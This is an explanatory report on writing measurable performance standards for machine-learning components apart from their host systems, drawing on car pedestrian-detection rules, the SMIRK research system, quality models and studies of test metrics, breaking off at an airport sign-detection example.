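# Measurable performance standards for machine-learning components, apart from their host systems

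## What is a performance standard for a learned model?

A learned model is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a computer obtains by training on data, not from hand-written rules. Many products now contain one. A car may use a learned model to find pedestrians in camera images, a phone to match a face, and a legal research tool to draft answers. The product or process around the model is its host system. The model seldom connects to the host system directly. In the car, pre-processing software must crop and resize the camera image before the model can take it in, and post-processing software converts the model's output into a form that the braking program can read. The model, the pre-processing and the post-processing together make up the machine-learning (ML) component.

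A performance standard specifies an outcome that a firm must achieve or avoid and lets the firm choose the method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) traces the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a shipbuilder to make the ship watertight but did not specify how. For a product that contains a learned model, a standard can apply at two levels. A host-level standard applies to the whole product, whatever is inside it. A component-level standard applies to the ML component, measured at its own inputs and outputs. Whether regulators can write good component-level standards is disputed, but a single product is enough to show what one looks like.

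### One car, two standards

US law contains a host-level standard for cars that brake for pedestrians. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a car to warn its driver and brake by itself so that it "does not collide with the pedestrian test mannequin". In the tests, an adult dummy crosses from the right at 5 km/h while the car approaches at any speed from 10 to 60 km/h, in daylight and, for some runs, in the dark on lower or upper beams. A child dummy emerges from behind two parked cars as the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h. In other runs the dummy stands still or moves along the lane ahead of the car. The track is dry, and the tests exclude rain and fog. To check for unnecessary braking, testers also drive at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and between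 two parked cars. On these runs the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to the driver's own braking.

None of these requirements concerns the accuracy of the pedestrian detector. Every car faces the same dummy, whether it uses a camera or a radar, and whether or not it uses a learned model. Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and an industry group's lawsuit challenging the rule was on hold in April, according to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 the responsible agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed delaying the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which cars of model year 2025 had trouble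 avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. When a car hits the dummy at night, the track test does not show whether the detector overlooked the dummy or the braking program waited too long.

A worked component-level standard for the same function comes from research. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an emergency-braking system called SMIRK, which runs only in a driving simulator, and wrote numerical requirements for its pedestrian recognition component. A radar watches for objects ahead. Once an object is less than four seconds from a collision, the system passes the current camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. Two of the requirements read, in substance:

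- The false negative rate must not exceed 7% within 50 metres.
- False positives per image must not exceed 0.1% within 80 metres.

Each of these combines a metric, the quantity testers measure, with a threshold, the value it must reach. A false negative occurs when the image shows a pedestrian and the network draws no box. A false positive is, roughly, a report of a pedestrian where there is none. To count either, testers need ground truth, the answers they treat as correct. In SMIRK, the simulator supplies these answers because it records where it places each pedestrian. For real photographs, people usually have to draw the boxes. Testers score the model on a test set, images that the developers must not have used in training. Borg and colleagues set aside 208,884 images for the final check, about 97% of them with a pedestrian, and gave the check to engineers who had not helped build the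 model.

The limits also apply only within an operating domain (engineers call it an operational design domain), the stated range of conditions in which the component has to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small: a single-lane country road with clear markings, a clear day with the sun overhead, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. Meeting the limits there doesn't show that SMIRK works at dusk or when two people cross together.

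The word "roughly" in the definition of a false positive covers a choice that changes the count. A predicted box almost never coincides with the true one, so Borg and colleagues compare the two by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(predicted ∩ true) / area(predicted ∪ true)

A detection counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, and otherwise as a false positive, even with a pedestrian in plain view. In one of the paper's example images, the predicted box is much larger than the person inside it. Its IoU is 0.4, so it is a false positive, although braking would have been the right response. The paper therefore uses "false positive" only for the model's errors and calls a wrong stop by the car "ghost braking". The more familiar false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of cases in which there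 was nothing to find. That rate could not be used here because every empty patch of every image is such a case, and there is no sensible way to count patches. The metric is therefore false positives per image.

The false negative rate depends on a similar choice. Within 50 metres the network missed 165 pedestrians. Borg and colleagues divide this by all 92,592 images in that range, with or without a pedestrian, to get 0.18%. Dividing by only the 87,012 images that show one gives 0.19%. The difference is trivial because most images in the test set show a pedestrian. In footage from an ordinary drive, where most images show no pedestrian, dividing by all images would give almost any detector a very low false negative rate.

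A component can meet its standard in a run that the host system fails. Borg and colleagues staged 25 simulated encounters between a car and a pedestrian. The component recognised the pedestrian at the earliest possible moment in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In both collisions, the pedestrian had started no more than 20 metres in front of the car.

### Four types of rule

Performance standards are one of several ways to regulate, and the names for these ways are confusing. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in an advisory report by the US National Academies on safety rules for dangerous industries, sorts rules by two features. A rule can require means (an action, such as using a certain technology) or ends (an outcome). It can also operate at the micro level, addressing one contributor to the problem that concerns the regulator, or at the macro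 level, addressing the problem itself. The middle column of the table below gives the chapter's own examples. The right-hand column applies the scheme to a pedestrian detector; only the 7% limit there comes from actual requirements, and the rest is illustrative.

| Type | Example from the National Academies | Counterpart for a pedestrian detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micro-means | Install a particular type of valve | Train the detector on images from night drives |
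| Micro-ends | An electrical component must pass a test for shock resistance | Keep the miss rate within 50 m at or below 7% |
| Macro-means | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Analyse the risks that the detector creates and keep a plan to control them |
| Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Do not injure pedestrians, or face liability |

A component-level standard is a micro-ends rule because it specifies a result, the miss rate, that is one of many contributors to the harm the regulator wants to reduce. The closest example in the chapter is the shock test for an electrical component, which also measures a part on its own against a pass mark.

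"Micro" here refers to a single factor behind a harm, rather than a small part of a system. The chapter can be confusing on this point, since it once describes micro-level rules as rules about components of a system, but its examples make the meaning clear. The National Academies class the US vehicle safety standards as micro-level because each deals with a single factor in crashes, such as lighting or braking. The test with the dummy is therefore also a micro-ends rule, although it puts a whole car on the track. The four types distinguish a miss-rate limit from a required training method or a duty to manage risk, but they don't distinguish a component-level standard from a host-level one, which depends on where the tester measures.

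Real rules also mix the types. The braking standard in the eCFR requires an outcome from the car, but the same section also requires the visual warning to the driver to be a certain symbol, lit steadily in red. The warning requirement is a micro-means rule, which an inspector can check at a glance. According to the Academies, such rules prevent a firm from using a better idea. Micro-ends rules allow it, but they require someone to measure the result, which can be costly or unreliable. Macro-means rules, usually called management-based regulation, require a firm to find, plan for and control its own risks. They suit risks whose outcomes are hard to measure directly. Macro-ends rules penalize a firm only after harm has occurred, so a firm that expects no accident, or expects bankruptcy to shield it, may largely ignore them.

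The label "performance-based" is used for both micro-ends rules and management-based ones. Cary Coglianese, who sat on the Academies' committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, object to this in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, in The Regulatory Review, where they call management-based rules "sometimes mislabeled". They are right, and the distinction matters in practice, because a management-based rule does not require a firm to reach any particular level of safety. A carmaker could analyse the risks of its detector, write the plan, train the staff and comply in full even if nobody had set a limit on missed pedestrians.

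Performance standards range from loosely to tightly specified. Coglianese and colleagues, who summarise a workshop of regulators and researchers, illustrate the difference with plants beside a railway. A loose rule requires the railway to control vegetation so that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility". A tight rule requires that vegetation "remains at least three feet away" from the track. Both rules specify an outcome and let the railway choose how to achieve it. The railway and the inspector must judge what counts as a hazard under the loose rule, whereas anyone with a tape measure can apply the tight one. However, a railway can comply with the tight rule without achieving its purpose, since a tall tree four feet from the rails may block the view of a signal.

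SMIRK has both general and exact requirements. One general requirement is that the component identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" once the radar reports an object within four seconds of collision. On its own, this is like the railway's fire hazard: it describes what everyone wants but gives a tester no number to compare with. The 7% limit within 50 metres is exact, like the three feet. Borg and colleagues derive the exact requirements from the general ones, and a component-level standard needs the exact ones to determine a pass or a fail.

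However, a standard's tightness is separate from the freedom it gives. Coglianese and colleagues point out that this freedom depends on how far the standard's target lies from the ultimate goal. A duty to prevent injuries in air crashes leaves an airline or manufacturer many options. A duty to give aircraft enough engine power to climb quickly leaves fewer, and a rule on the performance of one pump in a factory may leave hardly any. A limit on a detector's misses is more like the pump rule. The developer may choose any network and any training data, but a carmaker that could pass the dummy test with a mediocre detector and earlier braking gets no credit for the braking under a component-level rule.

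The workshop also distinguished performance that a regulator measures from performance that a regulator predicts. A sensor in a smokestack measures the emissions that the rule covers, while a simulation of a nuclear plant predicts how the plant would behave. A learned model's miss rate is both a measurement on the test images and a prediction for the images that the camera will produce next year.

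### Where the component ends

A component-level standard needs to define what the component includes. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) offers software engineers a definition in which an ML component consists of the trained model and the data pipeline, which turns data from the rest of the system into inputs for the model. The component also includes a post-processing step if the neighbouring software needs the model's outputs translated into a required format. The paper treats monitoring, the software that raises an alarm when the model's behaviour drifts, as a separate component of the host system.

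In SMIRK, this definition determines whether the pedestrian detector passes. Besides the network that finds pedestrians, the system contains an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects images unlike those in the training data so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues include the anomaly detector in the component, along with a set of common-sense checks, such as that pedestrians do not fly. They leave out the radar software and the brake control. They report results on the final test set with and without the anomaly detector.

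| Requirement | Limit applied | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produces twice the permitted number of false positives and fails. With the anomaly detector, it easily passes on that count but misses almost eighteen times as many pedestrians within 50 metres (2,927 instead of 165). On a strict reading, Lewis and colleagues' definition puts the anomaly detector outside the component, because rejecting an image is more than translating an output. The component therefore fails on that reading, though it passes on Borg and colleagues'. Neither reading is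 wrong, but a limit of 0.1% has no definite meaning until the standard lists the parts it applies to. A language model reaches its users through prompts, tools and filters, so there are more places to set the component's boundary.

In the last row of the table, the limit used in the results is looser than the written requirement. The requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences the component must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The results use a limit of 3%. The component with its anomaly detector fails in 2.3% of sequences, so it passes in the results even though it violates the written requirement.

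A buyer or regulator might want to specify more than accuracy. Software engineers use the term "quality attributes" for testable properties that show how well software serves its purpose beyond its basic function, and international standards list them. Lewis and colleagues object that the list for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, mixes properties of the component with properties of the whole system, which a team that only builds the model cannot test. Their example is co-existence, the ability of a product to work efficiently while sharing an environment and resources with other products, without harming them. If the pedestrian detector shares a computer with the car's lane-keeping software, testing the detector alone cannot show whether the lane-keeping software still gets enough computing time. Co-existence is therefore a property of the whole system, but the car's designers can turn it into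 requirements for the detector by limiting how much computing time and memory the detector uses, both of which can be measured by testing it alone.

To separate the levels, Lewis and colleagues collected 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two earlier studies and merged them into 80 groups. Four of them, two with a background in software engineering and two in data science, then labelled each group:

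- 44 groups apply to the component, so that a tester can check them there.
- 65 groups apply to the host system but place requirements on the component.
- 10 groups apply strictly to the host system, and only a test of the whole system can check them.

Forty groups, including fairness and response time, carry both of the first two labels, and only four belong to the component alone. (The counts add up to 79 groups instead of 80, and Lewis and colleagues do not explain the gap.) Before discussion, the four specialists agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 (this statistic measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Separating component from system is therefore partly a matter of judgement, even for specialists.

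The overlap is the most useful result here. Taken at face value, it means that 40 of the 44 properties a tester can check on the component also correspond to a need of the host system. For example, SMIRK's component must process at least ten images a second, which anyone can time without a car. The figure is ten because Borg and colleagues estimate that reacting any faster would hardly shorten the total braking distance, which is a property of the car. Testers can measure a component without its host system far more often than they can set its required score without considering that system.

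Lewis and colleagues distilled the 44 groups into a quality model of 30 attributes in seven categories: behaviour analysis, confidence, consistency, continued operation, maintenance and evolution, responsible AI, and security and privacy. Some attributes translate readily into metrics. Functional correctness covers accuracy and related measures, time behaviour covers response time and throughput, and repeatability means that equivalent inputs give equivalent results. Other attributes are much harder to turn into metrics. For example, "societal and ethical risk consideration" is the component's ability to mitigate the risk that its results pose to society, and it is hard to see how a tester could score that without knowing what the host system does with the results. Lewis and colleagues do supply at least one example test for each attribute in an open-source tool. However, the model is not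 itself a standard, because it lists attributes that a standard might cover but contains no thresholds.

Lewis and colleagues also surveyed practitioners by invitation in August and September 2025, and received 22 complete responses from a government technology centre, a research institute and a large industrial organisation. They asked which properties the respondents usually test in ML models, or should test, and received 128 answers. Accuracy made up about 19% of the answers, and latency, bias and inference quality about 6% each. Most other properties came up only once or twice. Lewis and colleagues interpret this as evidence that testing concentrates on the quality of predictions. The evidence is weak, as they partly concede, because the sample is small and the question does not separate what people do from what they think they should do. The result is, however, consistent with another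 of their findings, that more than half of the respondents had at most read about quality attributes.

The respondents rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important of the 30 attributes. They considered resistance to malicious use the hardest to test, and response time and the use of computing resources among the easiest. Several also wanted to add scalability, the ability to cope with growing demand, which was among the ten properties that respondents named most often. Lewis and colleagues had unanimously removed it from the list at an early stage because a test of scalability mostly measures the servers and the architecture around the model.

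## Why is it hard to write a testable criterion for a learned model?

Borg and colleagues could give SMIRK exact requirements partly because they controlled its simulated world. A carmaker that wants a similar criterion for real streets must first define who counts as a pedestrian, then settle other questions that didn't come up in the simulation.

### No complete rule to test against

Testers of ordinary software compare what a program does with a written specification of what it should do. Nobody has a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is why developers turn to machine learning. If engineers could write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, they could program the rule directly.

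*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, car and railway industries, tries to specify "pedestrian" using dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster defines the word as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" solves that problem, but the dictionary then defines "person" as "human", and each further definition replaces one undefined word with another. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a rule that mentions a leg, a torso, an arm and a head, and finds these as hard to specify as the pedestrian.

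Requirements written in formal logic can also depend on human judgment. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes a tool that translates structured English into formulas a computer can check. One example, for an aircraft taking off automatically, requires the perception system to detect a runway incursion at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. The formula states the requirement exactly, but someone still has to look at the runway and decide whether there was an incursion.

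Instead of a written specification, a trained model has what *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls a "learned specification", so a system with correct code can still behave wrongly, as when a detector misses a wheelchair user. A standard can therefore specify only part of the model's behaviour. It can set a miss rate for a certain collection of images, but meeting that rate does not guarantee similar behaviour on other images.

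### Disputed and missing answers

A miss rate is also only as accurate as its ground truth. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 specialists from five companies that work on perception for cars. One described annotators who had to mark whether each vehicle was in the car's own lane, and who were confused when the car was changing lanes because the answer was not obvious. Another suspected that annotators mark people less accurately on rainy nights than by day.

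The rainy nights are the more serious problem for a standard, because the labels are least accurate in the same conditions where the detector is likely to be least accurate. If the annotator and the detector both overlook a man in a dark coat, the test doesn't count it as a miss.

Labels also take time. Hu and colleagues estimate that a typical training set has 100,000 images with three labels each, and that each label takes two seconds. That comes to about 167 hours. Drawing boxes takes longer than choosing a category. Once the car is on the road, nobody labels what its camera sees, so the miss rate in actual use is unknown unless someone labels a sample.

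### What an average leaves out

The specialists Habibullah and colleagues interviewed also had trouble describing the operating domain. One asked how to define coverage for children. A team could sort its images by the child's size in the picture or by the surrounding conditions, but it would still need to know whether it had enough children and enough variety among them.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, suggest writing the domain as a table of conditions with the share of each. In their example, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. If pedestrians appear in the same proportions, and a detector misses 2% of them in the first three conditions and 45% on rainy nights, its average miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 45% = 6.3%. The detector would meet a 7% limit like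 SMIRK's despite its 45% miss rate on rainy nights.

The same thing can happen with groups of people. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) connected a widely used object detector, trained on general photographs, to a braking program in a driving simulator. With weather and clothing held fixed, the detector found adults fairly steadily but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. In moderate fog it missed the children again and sometimes detected adults late. The fog test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, too few to give a precise rate, but the failure was consistent enough to recognize without one. A test set made up mostly of adults would have hidden the failure to detect children.

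The obvious remedy is to report results separately for each condition and group, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two kinds of weather, two times of day and two age groups already make eight combinations, and each needs enough images of its own.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a well-chosen test set may fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) demonstrates this problem in training procedures it calls underspecified, meaning that they can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but may behave differently elsewhere.

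Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices during training, such as the starting weights. The researchers also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on about 300 million images, varying only the random choices in its final training stage. They ran all the copies on stress tests. Some tests used the ordinary test images with heavy artificial damage, and one, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

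| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary test images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

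The copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images. A copy's score on the ordinary test also did little to predict its score on damaged images, since every confidence interval for the correlation between the two scores included zero.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The performance of ten copies varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) does not explain the difference. The evidence is weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy on one skin type varied between copies by more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but the larger variation on another skin type was consistent with noise.

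Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any copy trained on those images is likely to rely on the ink, because doing so improves the test score. In the experiments with seeds, the data gave no basis for preferring one copy over another, so it was a matter of chance which copy worked better with a new camera. A pass therefore applies only to one set of trained weights, and the developer cannot carry it over to the next version, even if the data and the training program are unchanged.

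*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in the stress tests. It compared two versions of a classifier that had almost the same accuracy on the benchmark of damaged images that D'Amour and colleagues used. One version was clearly better when tested on noise of every strength. The benchmark uses five preset strengths for each kind of damage, and it has almost no mildly damaged images for this kind of noise. The study did not vary the seed alone, so it did not replicate the 2020 experiment. But it does mean that a standard with a stress test needs to state how severe the stress is and cover the range evenly.

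### Words that name no quantity

Buyers and regulators often want a model to be fair, safe or explainable. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) lists fairness and transparency among the requirements that are difficult to verify in AI systems. "Safe" is hard to define for an object detector in a car because the detector cannot hurt anyone by itself, and whether a missed object leads to an injury depends on the rest of the car. "Explainable" could refer to a heat map laid over the image or to a written reason, and a tester would need to know who is supposed to understand the explanation.

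"Fair" has the opposite problem, since it can be measured in several ways that can conflict. Suppose an invented model that refers patients to an eye specialist is tested on two groups of 1,000 people. The disease affects 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. The last two columns show two possible results for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equally reliable referrals |
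| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sick patients referred | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Healthy patients referred | 50 of 500 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| Share of referred patients who are sick | 89% | 67% | 89% |

If error rates are equal, a person's group doesn't affect their chance of a referral, whether they are sick or healthy. But referrals are then less reliable in group B, where a third of the referred patients are healthy. To make referrals equally reliable, the model has to refer healthy people in group A at four times the rate of healthy people in group B.

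Better training will not remove the conflict unless it removes the false alarms altogether. If p is the share of people who are sick (the base rate), s the share of sick people referred and f the share of healthy people referred, then

share of referred patients who are sick = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

When s and f are the same in both groups and neither is zero, this share is higher in the group with the higher p. A standard that only requires the model to be "fair" therefore lets the tester decide whether the model passes by choosing the metric. For a pedestrian detector, a maximum miss rate for each group is a better choice than equal miss rates, because a developer could make the rates equal by making the detector worse at finding adults.

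### Human sight as the reference

One answer to the missing rule is to use people as the reference. Hu and co-authors first proposed this in a short workshop paper, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), and tried it on an object detector. The 2022 paper develops it fully. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the model's either. Hu and colleagues turn this into numbers as follows:

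1. They choose the image changes. Starting from 50 kinds in two software libraries, they kept those that correspond to a hazard in a published checklist for computer vision and that can vary continuously. From these they picked eight, among them frost, blur, noise and brightness.
2. They measure how different each altered image looks. The measure, Δv, is 1 minus an established score for how much visual information survives the change. It is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the image, and it approaches 1 as the content disappears.
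3. They test people. About 2,000 online participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. For each kind of change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images. This gave 40,000 answers on altered images, and the researchers collected as many on the originals.
4. They find the limit, the value of Δv at which human accuracy drops significantly below its level on the originals. On ImageNet photographs the limit is 0.84 for frost and 0.87 for brightness, but only 0.48 for random shifts in colour.

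Within that limit, the model has to satisfy a requirement on its accuracy:

accuracy on altered images ≥ accuracy on original images

A further requirement, consistency, is that the model must keep its original answer after a change to the input as often as it does after a barely visible change. Testers can check this without ground truth, so it is useful where labels are scarce. It also reveals weaknesses that accuracy does not. On images damaged by compression, one classifier ranked second of seven at keeping its accuracy but last at keeping its original answers.

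Hu and colleagues checked 13 classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. They attribute this to training data that did not cover the range of changes. The pass rule is probably part of the reason too. A model passes on accuracy only if

loss of accuracy + 1.645 × standard deviation of the estimated loss ≤ 0

For ResNet-50 with added noise, this gives 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145, so it fails. But a model that lost no accuracy would also fail, because the second term is positive whenever there is any uncertainty. With the same uncertainty, ResNet-50 would have needed more than 100% accuracy on the noisy images to pass, because it was right on 99.5% of the originals. The rule for people was more lenient, counting them as unaffected unless their accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount.

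The finding that no model passed therefore makes the classifiers look worse than they were. The six trained on ImageNet lost only about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. The seven trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, did worse, and one lost eight points when the contrast changed. A usable standard would allow a small stated loss and require a test large enough to detect a loss of that size.

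The accuracy requirement is purely relative, so it also needs to be paired with another requirement. In the paper's toy example, a classifier that is right on a third of the images both before and after the change satisfies it. The method covers damage to the pixels, such as fog or blur, but not a pedestrian who is lying down or half hidden by a van. The limits are also specific to one kind of image. The limit for frost is 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a carmaker would have to repeat the human experiment with pictures from its own camera, and with pedestrians instead of cars. That is practical, since 5,000 answers at a fifth of a second each take 1,000 seconds of viewing. A harder problem to solve is that the method allows a model to miss whatever people miss at a glance, and buyers may want an emergency brake for exactly those moments.

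Shen and colleagues extended the approach to 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of damage and 21 models. They dropped the limit and compared average accuracy over the whole range of Δv, from an intact image to one with nothing left to see. No model matched people over the full range, although with one kind of noise the best three did better than people when Δv exceeded 0.85. Those models date from early 2024 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The finding that retraining can raise the score is more useful for a standard. After brief retraining on about 12,000 images, a ResNet-50's average accuracy on images blurred as if through textured glass rose from 0.47 to 0.65.

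### Data and test suites as specifications

Another answer is to use data to specify what words cannot. Delseny and colleagues argue that the training data set must count as part of the specification and meet the same demands as a written requirement, such as being correct, complete and consistent. Kuwajima and colleagues rely mainly on the test data, which they say the developer and customer should agree on at the start. Developers usually set aside part of a single data set for testing, so the test data resemble the training data but are only assumed to resemble real use. Kuwajima and colleagues sketch an alternative that also sets required error rates for each condition. In their example, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians on fine days and 85% on fine nights.

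Test data suit a performance standard better than training data do, since a compulsory training set would be a micro-means rule.

Experiments by Bennaceur and colleagues suggest that the result depends heavily on training data. They retrained their detector on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians. In scenarios where the car had previously hit the child every time, it now never did in normal weather, and it also braked successfully in fog. Retraining on 50 examples of failures made almost no difference. A larger network raised the general accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute this to the extra 1.6 milliseconds that the larger network needs per image, which is hard to believe because a car at 50 km/h travels about two centimetres in that time.

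When data serves as the specification, errors and gaps in the data become part of the specification. If the agreed test set contains no wheelchair users, a detector that fails to detect them can still meet the specification.

Behavioural test suites address this by testing named behaviours one at a time. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that such a suite can contain:

- A stratified test reports the score for each group separately, such as each skin type.
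- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera.
- A contrastive test changes one thing in an input and compares the outputs. For example, a model that rates how similar two sentences are should find "a doctor is walking" as close to "a woman is walking" as to "a man is walking".

These tests are concrete enough for a standard, and they detect differences that an average conceals. But a suite contains only the cases its developers thought of. Bennaceur and colleagues partly automate the search for cases with a program that generates traffic scenes from a list of permitted ingredients, prioritises scenes in which the car collides or brakes wrongly, and sets aside failures outside the operating domain. They don't claim that the search is complete, because it cannot vary an ingredient that nobody listed.

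### What development teams report

Interviews suggest that these difficulties are common in the car industry's everyday work. In Habibullah and colleagues' study, 17 of the 19 specialists talked about breaking a requirement for the whole car down into requirements for its parts. Several said that the traditional method works up to the learned component, where it becomes much harder to apply. One specialist could roughly estimate the accuracy a function needs, but not how precisely annotators must draw bounding boxes to achieve it. Another wondered whether finding every pedestrian would be good enough if half of the detections were false.

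Some teams begin with rough requirements and refine them as testing shows how the car behaves. This is a sensible way to learn about a problem, but the resulting requirements make a poor pass mark because the team can adjust them to fit the model.

Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025, about three years after the earlier interviews. The interviewees' main complaint was that teams retrain models and replace sensors faster than they update the written requirements and acceptance criteria, so the documents end up describing a system that no longer exists. One interviewee added that crash-test programmes, once uniform across Europe, now differ from country to country. Researchers in Gothenburg conducted both studies and drew largely on the Swedish car industry, so the studies are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often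 it happens.

### Rewriting "detects pedestrians reliably"

The table turns "detects pedestrians reliably" into a criterion for a detector that uses a car's front camera. The limits of 7% and 0.1% come from SMIRK, and the other details are illustrative.

| Element | Criterion |
| --- | --- |
| Input | Single images from the production camera, as the component receives them |
| Domain | Public roads at up to 60 km/h, by day or at night with headlights on, in dry weather, rain, or fog with at least 100 m of visibility; pedestrians within 50 m and at least half visible |
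| Ground truth | Every person outside a vehicle, including wheelchair users. Two annotators draw boxes independently and may consult earlier and later images; a third settles disagreements |
| Metric | The share of pedestrians for whom the component draws no box with an IoU of at least 0.5, and the number of false positives per image |
| Threshold | At most 7% of pedestrians missed, and at most 0.1% false positives per image |
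| Subgroups | The 7% limit applies separately to adults, children and wheelchair users in every combination of light and weather |
| Confidence level | In each subgroup, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is no higher than 7% |
| Action on failure | If the component fails for any group of people in some condition, the carmaker must not enable it in that condition. In use, the component signals when an image is outside the domain or its confidence is low |

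The criterion replaces a definition of "person" with a procedure in which the third annotator decides hard cases, such as a worker halfway down a manhole. The annotators are allowed to look at neighbouring images because someone invisible in one frame may be obvious half a second later. This reduces the risk that the annotators and the detector both miss the same man in a dark coat.

Three groups, two kinds of light and three kinds of weather make 18 subgroups, and how many images each one needs is a separate statistical question. The 7% limit also needs a justification from outside the component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), for example, uses a safety analysis of the larger system to set its limit for missing a certain airport sign at 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

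The signal in the last row matters only if the car responds to it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) surveys monitors, simple programs that check whether a safety property has been violated and then trigger a corrective action. Bennaceur and colleagues tried a response of this kind, in which the car began to brake gently when the detector was 30% confident of a pedestrian and braked fully above 85%. With the original detector, this reduced collisions with children from every run to 2 of 25 runs. A component-level standard can require the detector to supply the confidence score, but the host system controls the braking.

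Finally, if the carmaker retrains the detector to fix its results for children in fog, all 18 subgroups need testing again, including those the old version passed.

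## How can the model's target be derived from what the host system must achieve?

Engineers usually base a model's error limit, whether 2%, 7% or 20%, on what the host system must achieve. They decide how often the whole system may fail, give each part a share of that allowance, and convert the model's share into an error rate that testers can measure. The conversion is difficult because a single wrong output seldom makes the system fail, so the tolerable error rate depends on how the rest of the system combines the outputs.

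### An aircraft that watches for signs

The clearest worked example is in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, where Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center derives the target for a neural network that looks for "No Entry" signs at airports. The network is part of an emergency braking system that Pai adapts from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A camera films ahead of the aircraft as it taxis. Pre-processing software turns the video into images, the network reports whether each image contains a sign, and post-processing software combines these reports to decide whether a sign is there. If so, the system's controller warns the crew that the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the warning.

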